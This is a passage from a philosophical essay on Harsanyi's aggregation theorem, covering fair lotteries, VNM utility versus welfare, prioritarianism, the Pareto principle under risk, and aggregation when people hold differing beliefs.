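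Epstein and Segal agree about the genes but use the example against a plain sum of utilities. They suggest that before birth nobody had a better claim than anyone else to good genes. Genes were then assigned by a natural lottery, and a second lottery would make things worse. A plain sum, as Sen had pointed out, is indifferent to the reshuffle. Epstein and Segal also imagine that transplants have become safe and free, and that one person's organ fails. The state could leave that person with the bad luck or force someone picked at random to swap organs. If only the patients' utilities count, and they are alike, a plain sum is indifferent between the two policies, but a planner who treats the organ failure as a lottery that has already taken place opposes the swap.

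Another of Epstein and Segal's examples is harder for their theory to handle. The army must draft one of two people who differ only in that one has green eyes and the other blue. Drafting the green-eyed person is also a lottery if we consider the rule from before birth, when either of them might have had green eyes. Epstein and Segal reply that the rule is fine if society is not indifferent about whom to draft by the time the question comes up, and that their model doesn't determine whether society is indifferent. The model needs a starting date and a set of weights at that date, but doesn't specify either. Many arbitrary rules count as a fair draw if the starting date is before birth, but none does if it is this morning. The theory is coherent, but the answer to Harsanyi's question about which lotteries matter still depends on which starting date we choose.

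In *Fairness and Utilitarianism without Independence*, Ma and Safra (2016) use Harsanyi's impartial observer, who has an even chance of being Ann or Bob. Like Harsanyi, they assume that it makes no difference whether chance decides who the observer is or what happens to that person. If Ann gets the kidney outright, the observer has an even chance of being somebody with a kidney. By assumption, this is as good as being Ann for certain, with an even chance of the kidney. If a coin toss decides who gets the kidney, the observer is certain to be somebody with an even chance of it, which is just as good. The assumption therefore makes the gift and the toss equally good, even without independence.

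Their theorem combines this assumption with impartiality, respect for each person's own preferences, and a weak form of procedural fairness on which mixing never makes things worse when people disagree. It follows that the observer must be a utilitarian and every individual must satisfy independence. Anyone who strictly prefers the toss therefore has to hold that a real lottery is better than an accident of birth. That seems the right view for Diamond's supporters, and it is what most of us think about the green-eyed conscript. But they then have to give Harsanyi a reason why the lottery is better, and randomness can't be that reason because both are random.

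### Putting the unfairness into the outcome

John Broome, among others, defends independence by denying that the example violates it. Bob goes without a kidney whether he loses a fair draw or the hospital passes him over, but if the hospital passes him over, he also suffers unfair treatment. These are different outcomes, and we should describe them differently.

Suppose Bob's utility is 0 if he loses the toss and −0.1 if the hospital passes him over without one. Total utility is then 0.9 if the hospital gives Ann the kidney outright and 1 if it holds the toss, so the toss is better. This doesn't violate independence, because the toss is no longer a mixture of the two outright gifts. The hospital will accept up to a 10% risk of ruining the kidney to hold the toss. It won't toss again after Ann has won, because the result of a fair draw is already as good as another draw would be.

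The same idea works more generally if we define a social state as an allocation together with the procedure that produced it. Each person's utility can then reflect their own view of which procedures are fair. Segal describes a related approach by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, who give each individual a self-interested preference, a preference about fairness and an actual preference that shows in choices. The taste for lotteries then comes from the individuals, whereas in Epstein and Segal's theory people care only about their own welfare and the taste for lotteries exists only at the level of society.

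Critics usually object that redescribing outcomes can make any preference satisfy independence. If someone prefers strawberries to apples, but prefers a coin toss involving apples to the same toss involving strawberries, we can invent the outcome "an apple after a coin toss" and say that it tastes better. Independence then rules out no preferences, so a theorem that relies on it proves nothing. A defender can answer that we should separate two outcomes only when the difference between them is a good reason to care. Unfairness is such a reason, but a coin toss's supposed effect on the taste of an apple isn't. This restriction is sensible, but it requires us to settle what matters before we can use the axioms, so we can't use them to show Diamond that fair chances don't matter.

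Redescription also restricts which lotteries are possible, as it did with reckless acts. "Bob loses a fair draw" can't happen with certainty, because a draw that Bob is certain to lose isn't fair. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that Diamond's example requires careful descriptions, but warn that nobody has yet shown whether we can redescribe outcomes without contradiction. If the unfairness is bad but not bad *for Bob*, who may never learn how the hospital decided, it doesn't enter anyone's utility. Counting it then violates Pareto indifference, so redescription saves one of Harsanyi's premises only by giving up another.

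### Are chances good in themselves?

Bradley and Stefánsson prefer to change the account of what is good for Ann and Bob. They start with a condition for when a planner should toss a coin. Suppose the prize is $100 and the planner thinks that one person having it is exactly as good as both having $40. If Ann and Bob each value an even chance of the prize at $50, the planner should toss, because each of them then has something worth more than $40. If they dislike risk so much that the chance is worth only $30 to them, the planner should give one of them the money outright. In general, when people have the same attitude to risk, a planner who respects their unanimous preferences favours the toss exactly when the planner is more averse to inequality than they are to risk. A planner who uses Harsanyi's sum is indifferent between tossing and giving the prize outright. In VNM utility, an even chance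 of a prize worth 1 is worth one half to each person, and the sum treats giving one person the prize as exactly as good as giving each person one half.

The standard form of rank-dependent utility, the most popular theory in which people weigh probabilities unequally, makes the coin toss harder to justify. If Ann and Bob treat a probability p as if it were p², an even chance of the kidney is worth only ¼ to each of them. The toss then has a total value of ½, while giving the kidney outright to one of them has a total value of 1.

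Bradley and Stefánsson's theory treats chances as goods with diminishing marginal value, like money, so the first 50% chance of a kidney is worth more than the second. If a certain kidney is worth 1 to each patient and an even chance is worth 0.6, the coin toss adds up to 1.2. A planner who only adds up what is good for people will therefore toss the coin, without any special concern for fairness. They defend the assumption independently of fairness, because it also explains why people avoid bets with unknown probabilities. Harsanyi can't adopt it, because people who value chances this way themselves violate the VNM axioms.

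Oddly, this means the best lottery may be biased. Suppose a chance p of getting the kidney is worth √p to Ann and p to Bob, so that both value the kidney itself at 1. A fair toss gives a total value of 0.71 + 0.5 = 1.21, but a 25% chance for Ann and a 75% chance for Bob gives 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. Ann gets the smaller chance because she values small chances more than Bob does. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that lotteries can be biased for reasons like this, but point out that hospitals rarely know enough about people's attitudes to act on them, and that rewarding an attitude to risk encourages people to develop it. This still seems very different from Diamond's idea of a fair shake, which didn't depend on how much each patient valued having a chance.

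### What survives without expected utility

If independence causes the trouble, we might expect the indifference between gift and toss to disappear once we drop the axiom for everybody. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, show that it doesn't have to. They assume a single ranking of prospects, where a prospect is a probability distribution over how well a person's life goes. The ranking covers comparisons between people, so it can rank Ann's prospect against Bob's. It need not satisfy independence, continuity or even completeness. Three conditions connect it to the combined preference:

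- If each person has the same prospect under two lotteries, the lotteries are equally good.
- If everyone is certain to fare exactly alike under each of two lotteries, the combined preference ranks the lotteries as the individual ranking ranks the prospects.
- If a lottery is one part of a mixture, swapping people's places within that part makes the mixture neither better nor worse.

These conditions allow only one combined preference, which ranks each lottery by the prospect of someone with an equal chance of being each person. Any lottery can be divided into equal shares, one for each way of rearranging the people, with the people in each share rearranged accordingly. By the third condition, the new lottery is as good as the original, and it gives everyone the same prospect, the average of the original ones. By the first condition, it is also as good as a lottery in which they all share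 a single fate drawn from that average prospect, and the second condition ranks lotteries of that kind. The conditions therefore imply the ranking of Harsanyi's observer without requiring anyone to imagine being someone else.

Giving the kidney to Ann is the same as two half shares of giving it to her. A single swap of the two patients in one of those shares produces the coin toss, so the third condition implies that the two options are equally good. Diamond's supporters therefore have to reject the third condition as well as independence, which is a much stronger requirement.

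When the individual ranking satisfies the VNM axioms, the combined preference follows total expected utility, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Otherwise it can be quite different. Suppose there are four people and the individual ranking uses rank-dependent utility with squared probabilities.

| Distribution | Score |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (5, 0, 1, 1) | 0.81 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| (5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.31 |

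The first distribution beats the second, but the fourth beats the third. In both comparisons, the first two people have either 1 each or 5 and 0, while the other two stay at the same level. The ranking reverses because that level differs between the two comparisons, which can't happen with a sum. With a more extreme attitude to risk, the rule becomes Rawls's principle of helping the worst off. So a planner can care a great deal about unequal results when nothing is left to chance and still see no value in a fair draw.

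McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that dropping independence makes the Pareto conditions harder to maintain. Suppose Bob gets 1 whatever happens, and Ann can have either 1 for certain or an even chance of 4.1 and nothing. With squared probabilities, the gamble is worth ¼ × 4.1 ≈ 1.03 to Ann, so she prefers it, and Bob is indifferent. But the averaged prospect scores only 0.76 with Ann's gamble and 1 without it, so the combined preference is against the gamble even though it affects only Ann. They show that the third condition and a full Pareto principle together imply nearly the usual form of independence, so Harsanyi could have derived most of the axiom from premises about people.

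### Can a value hypothesis have a claim to a fair chance?

The judge in the Holmes case spoke of people with "equal rights", and Diamond's example depends on Bob's claim to the kidney. Suppose that instead of Ann and Bob there are two value hypotheses, H and K. An agent gives each 50% credence, puts them on the same scale, and has one indivisible project to award. The weighted sum ranks choosing H's project and tossing a coin equally, which seems correct here. If K is false, the agent had no reason to give it a chance. If K is true, what matters is that K's project goes ahead, and an even chance of that is worth half as much as a certainty. With λ = 0.5, Epstein and Segal's rule would have the agent accept an 18% chance of losing the project altogether in order to toss the coin, even though the toss would not treat anybody better.

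Changing the weights after a draw makes even less sense. In the example with health and money, the two people began as equals and ended with extra weights of 12 and 2 because of how a coin landed. A hypothesis should gain or lose influence when the agent learns something about what is good, and a coin toss isn't evidence about that.

Fair chances can still matter to such an agent, for example when H and K are the views of actual people it acts for, such as members of a family or citizens of a town. Those people may well have claims to a fair procedure, and the dispute between Diamond and Harsanyi fully applies to them.

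The agent may also give some credence to the view that fair chances matter. Suppose it has 30% credence that passing Bob over without a draw is a wrong worth −0.1, on a scale where the kidney is worth 1 under every hypothesis. Giving the kidney to Ann outright then scores 0.97 and the toss scores 1, so the agent tosses, and would accept a risk of up to 3% of ruining the kidney to do so. This requires that, under the fairness view, being passed over is a different outcome from losing a draw, as Broome recommends. If both outcomes are simply Bob going without a kidney, preferring the toss violates independence, and the view has no VNM utility for the agent to add.

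## Is the weighted sum a sum of anything that matters?

If we accept every premise of Harsanyi's theorem, the combined utility is a weighted sum of the parties' VNM utilities. For a society, Harsanyi took this to be utilitarianism. But VNM utilities summarise preferences between gambles, whereas utilitarians want to add up welfare, or how well people's lives go. If VNM utility and welfare differ, the theorem's weighted sum is not the sum utilitarians want.

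### Sen's two sets of numbers

The economist Amartya Sen pressed this objection in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976). He also shared Diamond's doubts about independence, but here he grants Harsanyi the axiom. He makes the point with an imaginary conversation in which one speaker judges how well off two people, whom we can call Ann and Bob, would be under two policies.

| | Ann | Bob | Sum |
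|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare under x | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Welfare under y | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| VNM utility under x | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| VNM utility under y | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The speaker recommends x, although y has the higher total welfare. This doesn't violate any of the VNM axioms. The VNM utilities come from gambles over being in one person's position or another's. The speaker considers a welfare of 5 exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of 10 and a 30% chance of 0, even though the gamble's expected welfare is 7. A welfare of 5 therefore has a VNM utility of 7, and a welfare of 2 has a VNM utility of 4. The speaker maximises a sum of these utilities, as the theorem requires, but not a sum of welfare.

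Harsanyi had accused Sen of wanting a curved function of VNM utilities. Sen replied that he had never proposed one and that the idea would have been "grotesque". He objected that Harsanyi had defined utilities so that their only use was to be added, and that a real justification of utilitarianism would need premises further from its conclusion. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, quote Sen's verdict from the following year that the theorem yields "only linearity".

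In a reply that Greaves quotes, Harsanyi accused Sen of being a utilitarian in disguise and called his terminology a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". The accusation is mistaken because Sen's speaker gives up 3 of the 10 available units of welfare to make Ann and Bob more equal, which a classical utilitarian would never do.

Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, pointed out that the VNM axioms concern only the order of lotteries. Expected utility is a convenient way to represent that order, but any increasing function of it represents the same order. Suppose the combined preference follows the sum of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities, a + b. If we instead represent each person's preferences by the exponential of their expected utility, the same combined preference follows a product, because eᵃ × eᵇ = eᵃ⁺ᵇ. Weymark concludes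 that we shouldn't attach any significance to the formula being a sum.

He is right about the formula, but the ranking stays the same however we write it. Harsanyi's premises still rule out other rankings, such as one that follows the product ab, but they don't determine how a and b relate to welfare.

### Why attitudes to risk and inequality go together

We saw at the start that adding square roots of welfare favours (5, 5), where two people have 5 units each, over (10, 0), where one has 10 and the other has none. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, this apparent rival to Harsanyi's rule is the same rule if each person's VNM utility is the square root of their welfare. The result is prioritarianism, Derek Parfit's name for the view that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off the person who receives it. If VNM utility is instead the square of welfare, the sums are 50 for (5, 5) and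 100 for (10, 0), so the unequal outcome is better. Harsanyi's premises are compatible with all of these views.

Harsanyi's axioms do connect inequality with risk. Suppose we add an impartiality condition, that it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare. Then the distributions (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally good, and by independence a coin toss between them is as good as either. The toss gives each person an even chance of 10 or 0. If a sure 5 is as good for each person as this gamble, then by Pareto indifference (5, 5) is as good as the toss, and therefore as good as (10, 0). If a sure 5 is better for each person, then by strong Pareto (5, 5) is better than (10, 0).

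The right attitude to inequality between people depends on the right attitude to risk within each life. With square-root utilities, a sure 2.5 is as good for each person as an even chance of 10 or 0. So (2.5, 2.5) is as good as (10, 0), even though it has half the total welfare.

This constrains prioritarians. Suppose Bob has 5 units of welfare whatever happens, and Ann can have either a sure 5 or an even chance of 11 or 0. If risk to Ann's welfare isn't bad for her in itself, the gamble is better for her, because its expected welfare is 5.5. A prioritarian who adds the square roots of welfare in each outcome still rejects it, since Ann's part of the sum is 2.24 for the sure thing and 1.66 for the gamble. Rejecting the gamble is worse for Ann and better for nobody, which violates strong Pareto. If it is instead better for people to be cautious with their own welfare, utilitarians can violate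 strong Pareto by accepting gambles that are worse for someone and better for nobody.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out a less welcome consequence of impartiality. Everyone's VNM utility must depend on welfare in the same way, so the same attitude to risk must be right for everybody. Suppose Ann's utility is the square root of her welfare and Bob's is proportional to his, scaled so that 10 units of welfare give either of them a utility of 3.16. If Ann has 2.5 units and Bob has 10, their utilities sum to 4.74. If they swap places, the sum is 3.95. The sum isn't impartial, because it is higher when Ann is the worse-off one. Dropping from 10 units to 2.5 lowers her utility by less than it would lower Bob's, because she is more cautious.

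### Bernoulli's hypothesis

To get from Harsanyi's theorem to utilitarianism, we need VNM utility to be a linear function of welfare. Broome proposed an assumption that implies this and called it Bernoulli's hypothesis. It states that one prospect is at least as good for someone as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as high. The hypothesis allows caution with money, since a person's first $1,000 may add more to their welfare than their second, but it rules out caution with welfare itself.

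Broome admits that this seems implausible at first. Suppose someone's life will contain 50 units of welfare, and they are offered a 51% chance of doubling this and a 49% chance of ending up with none. The gamble has an expected welfare of 51, so the hypothesis implies that they would be better off accepting it, though most of us would call that reckless.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence of risk neutrality. If impartiality requires everyone to share one attitude to risk, neutrality stands out because it treats gains and losses symmetrically. This argument is weak because a shared square-root function would satisfy impartiality equally well. And if it is hard to believe that everyone must share one attitude, that is a reason to doubt the premises that require it.

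Broome uses the hypothesis more radically. He suggests that welfare may not come in definite amounts until we define them, and he uses the hypothesis as the definition. If an even chance of a banana or a coconut is exactly as good for Ann as a sure apple, then by definition going from a coconut to an apple improves her welfare as much as going from an apple to a banana. He compares this to a pair of scales on which a banana and a coconut in one pan balance two identical apples in the other.

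On this definition, the 51% gamble is no longer a counterexample, because if turning it down is better, the winning life wasn't twice as good. But we also can't say that someone is cautious about welfare, and "maximise total welfare" only means "maximise the sum of VNM utilities", which Sen never denied. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that Broome and Mathias Risse noticed a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but argues that their point still fails as a normative defence of Harsanyi.

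### Did "well-being" have a scale to begin with?

Greaves defends Harsanyi against the charge that such a definition changes the subject. We can easily tell which of two cube-shaped packages is bigger. But the question of whether a package "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide has no answer until we decide whether "twice as big" means twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume.

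Greaves calls the whole dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". She thinks that before the 1940s, the utilitarians' use of "well-being" may have settled which lives are better than which, but not how much better. In her view, Harsanyi then chose one way to make the word precise, much as physicists after Einstein had to decide which of two quantities to call "mass". Given that choice, his theorem shows that utilitarianism, or at least its weighted form, is true if his premises are.

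Her argument works only if the word's meaning did not already include another scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several candidate scales, most of which rest on debatable assumptions.

| How to measure differences in welfare | What the method assumes |
|---|---|
| Find how many people's small gains balance one person's large gain | Welfare adds up across people, which is what Harsanyi set out to prove |
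| Find how many years in one state are worth a year in another | Welfare adds up over time, so extra years don't have diminishing returns |
| Find how much pleasure would make up for the loss of another good | Different goods contribute independently |
| Count the just noticeable steps in pleasure | Only pleasure matters, and each step is equally important |
| Measure hormone levels or the firing rates of neurons | Only pleasure matters, and the same physical change always matters equally |
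| Compare changes directly, such as illness to health with health to luxury | The comparisons are consistent with each other |

Greaves argues that the VNM scale fits our use of the word better than any physical scale. The VNM scale comes from judgments about which prospects are better, so it has some connection to how much a change matters. A scale that counted noticeable steps in happiness could put two levels far apart even if we would ordinarily consider them close.

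The last row of the table is harder for her to dismiss. People do compare changes without thinking about gambles, and Greaves calls it a platitude that $100 improves someone's well-being more if they are very poor than if they are comfortable. Any precise definition of "well-being" has to respect such comparisons. If we could make enough of them, they would determine a scale on their own, and whether VNM utility matched it would be a substantive question. Her defence works best if these comparisons are few and rough, which is plausible for whole lives but less so for everyday matters such as pain relief.

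Even if Greaves is right, Harsanyi gains little against the prioritarians, because the same ranking of policies counts as prioritarian on another permissible scale. A prioritarian can accept the theorem and Greaves's account of the word without changing their mind about any policy.

### Starting from a utilitarian ranking

Sen objected that Harsanyi had no independent concept of welfare for the sum to be a sum of. Fleurbaey and Mongin supply one. They begin with a utilitarian who ranks riskless options by total welfare, w₁ + … + wₙ, and has not yet considered any gambles. Their main proof assumes that:

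- The options are allocations of goods, and we can move between any two of them along a continuous path of options.
- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the VNM axioms and are continuous, and so are the welfare measures.
- People's welfare levels can vary independently of one another. More exactly, the set of achievable combinations of welfare levels has a connected interior, and every combination is in that interior or on its edge.
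- Each person's preferences rank riskless options in the same order as that person's welfare.
- The utilitarian ranking has an extension to lotteries that satisfies the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference.

None of these assumptions states directly that VNM utility measures *amounts* of welfare. The proof derives this by describing the extended ranking in two ways. By Harsanyi's theorem, it has a VNM utility function b₁u₁ + … + bₙuₙ. For riskless options, it follows total welfare, so the same function is also f(w₁ + … + wₙ) for some increasing f. Each person's utility is an increasing function of their own welfare, uᵢ = fᵢ(wᵢ). Therefore

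f(w₁ + … + wₙ) = b₁f₁(w₁) + … + bₙfₙ(wₙ).

If Ann's welfare rises by one unit, the right-hand side goes up by an amount that doesn't depend on Bob's welfare. On the left, the extra unit is added to a total that includes Bob's welfare. The two sides can match for every level of Bob's welfare only if f rises by the same amount wherever it starts, which means f is linear. Each fᵢ must then be linear too, so each person's VNM utility measures their welfare.

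Fleurbaey and Mongin then apply Harsanyi's theorem a second time, to anyone else whose ranking satisfies the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference. This person must rank riskless options by a weighted sum of welfare, a₁w₁ + … + aₙwₙ, even if they did not start out as a utilitarian. The weights are positive under strong Pareto, but they may be unequal, which Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge is a weakness from a utilitarian point of view.

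The argument depends mostly on the last assumption. Suppose people's VNM utilities are the square roots of their welfare. The utilitarian ranks (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) equally, so by independence a coin toss between the first two is as good as (5, 5). But each person is indifferent between the toss and a sure 2.5, so by Pareto indifference the toss is as good as (2.5, 2.5). Then (5, 5) and (2.5, 2.5) are equally good, although the first contains twice as much welfare. No extension of the required kind exists if people are cautious about welfare.

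Fleurbaey and Mongin argue that Harsanyi couldn't consistently reject the assumption, since he thought that all social rankings should satisfy these conditions, and they know of no other utilitarian who would. But a prioritarian can use the same proof. If we rank by the total of the square roots of welfare, and assume that this ranking has a suitable extension, then people's VNM utilities are linear in the square roots of their welfare, and anyone who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions is a weighted prioritarian. To choose between the two starting points, we need to know whether people are risk-averse about welfare, which Bernoulli's hypothesis was supposed to settle. Fleurbaey and Mongin claim to have answered Sen, but not to have established utilitarianism.

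Greaves has a different complaint about the proof. If "well-being" had no definite scale before decision theory, then w₁ to wₙ don't refer to anything, and adding them to the theorem doesn't help.

### Can choices reveal welfare separately?

Dietrich (2026), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, tries to derive a separate scale for welfare from rankings of lotteries alone. He thinks VNM utility reflects both a person's welfare and their attitude to risk in welfare. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, likewise argue that attitudes to "pure risk" and the marginal utility of money separately affect how people gamble.

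The same concave utility function for wealth can have many explanations. Each extra dollar may add less to a person's welfare than the last, with the person neutral about welfare risk. Each dollar may instead add the same amount if the person is averse to welfare risk, or even more than the last if the person is averse enough.

To choose between these explanations, Dietrich assumes that a person's attitude to welfare risk is the same at every level of welfare. For example, if an even chance of 1 or 2 units is as good as a sure 1.4, then an even chance of 2 or 3 must be as good as a sure 2.4. He also assumes that situations can be arbitrarily good or bad, and he fixes the zero and unit of welfare at a reference point such as the poverty line. Under some technical conditions, only one welfare function then fits a given ranking of lotteries.

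The utility functions we used for dividing budgets have marginal utility x^(−γ). On Dietrich's method, welfare is the logarithm of wealth for every γ. Someone with γ = 2 is therefore averse to welfare risk, and someone with γ = 1 is neutral. Someone with γ = ½, whose utility is the square root of wealth, likes welfare risk despite being averse to risk in money.

So VNM utility isn't the only scale we can extract from choices. But the last case shows that the method relies heavily on the assumption that welfare has no limits. The square root of wealth has a minimum at zero wealth, while the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. If there is a limit to how bad a life can be, the method gives the wrong scale.

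If everyone is equally averse to risk on Dietrich's scale, Harsanyi's sum gives priority to the worse off, and Dietrich concludes that Harsanyi was in effect a prioritarian. He suggests that utilitarians could instead add up welfare and apply people's average risk attitude to the total. This rule satisfies the VNM axioms but not the Pareto condition. A coin toss between welfare levels of (10, 0) and (0, 10) for two people always gives a total of 10, so under this rule it is as good as (5, 5), even if both people would rather have a sure 5.

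### Amounts of value and caution about value

A value hypothesis can also combine a claim about amounts of value with an attitude to risk. One hypothesis might be that the value of funding a cause is the square root of the money spent, and that we should maximise expected value. Another might be that value is proportional to the money spent, but that we should be cautious and maximise the expected square root of value. The agent adds VNM utility functions, and these two hypotheses have the same one, so they lead to the same split of a budget. Splitting the budget this way therefore doesn't show that the agent thinks returns diminish.

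The argument that everyone must share one attitude to risk doesn't apply here, because an agent has no reason to be impartial between hypotheses. But if hypotheses differ in their attitudes to risk, a shared unit of value isn't enough to put their utilities on a common scale. Suppose an agent has equal credence in H and K, which measure value in the same unit. H is neutral about risk, while K ranks lotteries by the expected square root of value. If we match their utilities at 1 unit of value, H dominates decisions with high stakes, just as linear utility dominated square-root utility over a large budget. If we match them at 100 units, 1 unit is worth 1 under H and 10 under K, so K dominates decisions with low stakes. The agent has to decide how much must be at stake for the two hypotheses to count equally, and neither hypothesis implies an answer.

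## Should a preference that all parties share always be followed?

Pareto indifference can conflict with a concern for equality. Suppose one coin toss gives Ann and Bob utilities of either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and another gives them either (1, 1) or (0, 0). Both are indifferent between the tosses, but only the second is certain to leave them equally well off. Someone who wants equal results may therefore prefer the second, which violates Pareto indifference.

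### Deciding as if you knew how the coin would land

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue that such a person can be right to override a unanimous preference. In their main example, two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. She can make only one of two medicines, and both children will get it. The first leaves both with considerably impaired sight (utility 0.8). The second gives one child perfect sight (utility 1) and leaves the other with severely impaired sight (utility 0.65), and each child is equally likely to get the better result. Each child's expected utility from the second medicine is 0.825, so the Pareto condition favours it.

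If Teresa knew which child would be lucky, she would be choosing between (0.8, 0.8) and (1, 0.65). Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that she would rightly choose the equal outcome whichever child was lucky, because helping the worse-off child matters more than a slightly larger total. They argue that since Teresa already knows what she would choose with full information, she should choose it now. Under their Principle of Full Information, if you would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state of the world, you should rank them that way before you know the state.

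A defender of the Pareto condition could argue that Teresa can tell each child she did what a guardian with her information would have wanted for him. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that Teresa consults guardians to find out what is good for the children, and a better-informed guardian is a better guide to that. If Teresa knew that Bill would lose but his guardian didn't, the guardian's consent would not justify her choice. In the actual case, she doesn't know which child will lose, but she does know that one of the two guardians would object if fully informed.

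The principle doesn't settle the case of a single patient, because Teresa would want Adam to take the gamble in one state but not in the other. It also doesn't rank the two coin tosses we started with, because (1, 1) is better than (1, 0) if both coins land heads, but (0, 1) is better than (0, 0) if both land tails.

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, ranks risky situations by adding a weak Pareto condition, which applies only when everyone is certain to end up as well off as each other. This supports the rule we met earlier. For a planner who adds square roots, that rule scores the first toss 0.25 and the second 0.5. This planner considers either result of the first toss as good as 0.25 for each person. Ann and Bob share the risk of the second toss equally, so the planner values it as they do. Adding the square roots in each outcome and then averaging would instead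 score both tosses 1.

### The utilitarian reply

A utilitarian who measures welfare by these utilities will reject the assumption that Teresa should prefer (0.8, 0.8) to (1, 0.65). The totals are 1.6 and 1.65, so a fully informed utilitarian would choose the second medicine in either state, and the Principle of Full Information and the Pareto condition both favor it. We can't combine both principles with Teresa's concern for equality, but the example doesn't show which of the three to give up. The utilitarian can add that Teresa's concern for equality leads her to choose a medicine that is worse for each child given all her evidence.

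One of Fleurbaey's own results strengthens this reply. Suppose Bob has a utility of 2 whatever happens, and Ann can have either a sure 2 or a coin toss between 4.01 and 0.01. The toss is slightly better for Ann and doesn't affect Bob, so it seems better overall. Now suppose Ann and Bob could instead share a toss that gives them both 2.99 or both 0.99. Each would rather have a sure 2. So Ann's toss is better than both having a sure 2, which is better than the shared toss.

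| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann tosses alone | (4.01, 2) | (0.01, 2) |
| Ann and Bob share a toss | (2.99, 2.99) | (0.99, 0.99) |

But a planner who adds square roots prefers the shared toss whether the coin lands heads or tails. The Principle of Full Information then implies that the shared toss is better, which contradicts the previous ranking. Fleurbaey proves that, in general, planners can avoid such contradictions only by following a weighted sum. His premises are much weaker than Harsanyi's. He requires the planner to respect unanimous preferences only when some people share a risk equally and everyone else faces no risk, and he replaces the independence axiom with a condition like the Principle of Full Information.

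Egalitarians therefore have to let Bob's level of welfare influence whether Ann should take a risk that doesn't affect him. Some will accept this, because they care about how Ann fares compared with Bob. But Fleurbaey points out that the only people who really face no risk are the dead, so the right policy on climate change could depend on how well people lived in the Middle Ages. If egalitarians leave the dead out of the calculation, their evaluation changes as people die. Utilitarians don't have to accept either of these unattractive options.

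In 2009, a US task force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the benefits. Screening would have helped women with undiagnosed cancer, who ended up worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor acting as a patient's agent shouldn't recommend something that is bad for her in expectation. But they think public officials also have a duty to the worst off, so a small expected benefit to everyone isn't enough to justify a policy.

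As we saw, none of this applies to value hypotheses, which can't end up badly off.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Ann and Bob agreed about the coin. Harsanyi's theorem requires such agreement, because VNM lotteries come with probabilities that everyone accepts. In 1954, Leonard Savage developed a theory of choice without given probabilities. In it, each option specifies what happens in each state of the world. If a person's preferences among these options satisfy Savage's axioms, we can derive both a utility function and a probability for each state from them. Two people can satisfy all the axioms and still disagree about how likely rain is.

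Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use a duel to show how following a shared preference can go wrong. Two gentlemen may fight, and either can back out. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. If each is 85% sure that he will win, his expected utility from the duel is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1, so both prefer to fight. The Pareto condition then implies that society should prefer the duel too.

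Suppose we average the gentlemen's utilities instead. The average is (1 − 5)/2 = −2 whoever wins, compared with 0 if they don't fight. Averaging their beliefs gives each man an even chance of winning, but the probabilities don't affect the result. So averaging both beliefs and utilities overrules their shared preference to fight.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. He imagines a poor country with old traditions, whose people all want a bridge to a rich, modern neighbour. Some expect the bridge to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The others love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Mongin argues that an outside funder has no reason to build the bridge just because everyone wants it. The funder should be persuaded by people's reasons for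 their preferences, and here those reasons conflict.

He doesn't claim that the funder should refuse, and he distinguishes preferring something from deciding on it. If the people voted for the bridge, democratic principles might give the result authority, but that argument would be separate from the Pareto condition.

Averaging can support the same choice as spurious unanimity. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, a policy gives one person a utility of 20 and the other −10 in one state, and the reverse in another. Each person assigns a 60% probability to the state in which they gain, so each expects a utility of 8. They can't both be right about the probabilities, but the policy is still a good idea because the average utility is 5 in both states.

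### Why the theorem breaks down

The conflict between Pareto and averaging is one case of a general impossibility. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved a version in 1979 for procedures that combine beliefs and values separately. Mongin proved another in 1995 that is closer to Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose two parties and the combined preference all satisfy Savage's axioms, the combined preference satisfies strong Pareto, and there is at least one pair of options that the parties rank the same way. Then the parties can't differ in both their utilities and their beliefs. If the combined preference only has to respect unanimous strict preferences, a combination can exist, but it must match either one party's beliefs or one party's utilities.

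We can see why with an example from Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*. Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, which will be either red or green. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. By the reasoning behind Harsanyi's theorem, the Pareto condition requires the combined preference to follow a weighted sum of their expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own probabilities. With equal weights, the score of a plan is

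½ × [0.9u_A(red) + 0.1u_A(green)] + ½ × [0.1u_B(red) + 0.9u_B(green)],

where u_A(red) is Alice's utility from what the plan does if the cake is red, and so on. Alice's utility therefore counts nine times as much as Bob's if the cake is red, and a ninth as much if it is green. The combined preference would rather give the cake to Alice in the first case and to Bob in the second. But Savage's axioms require outcomes to have the same ranking in every state, and nobody thinks that the colour makes a cake better or worse.

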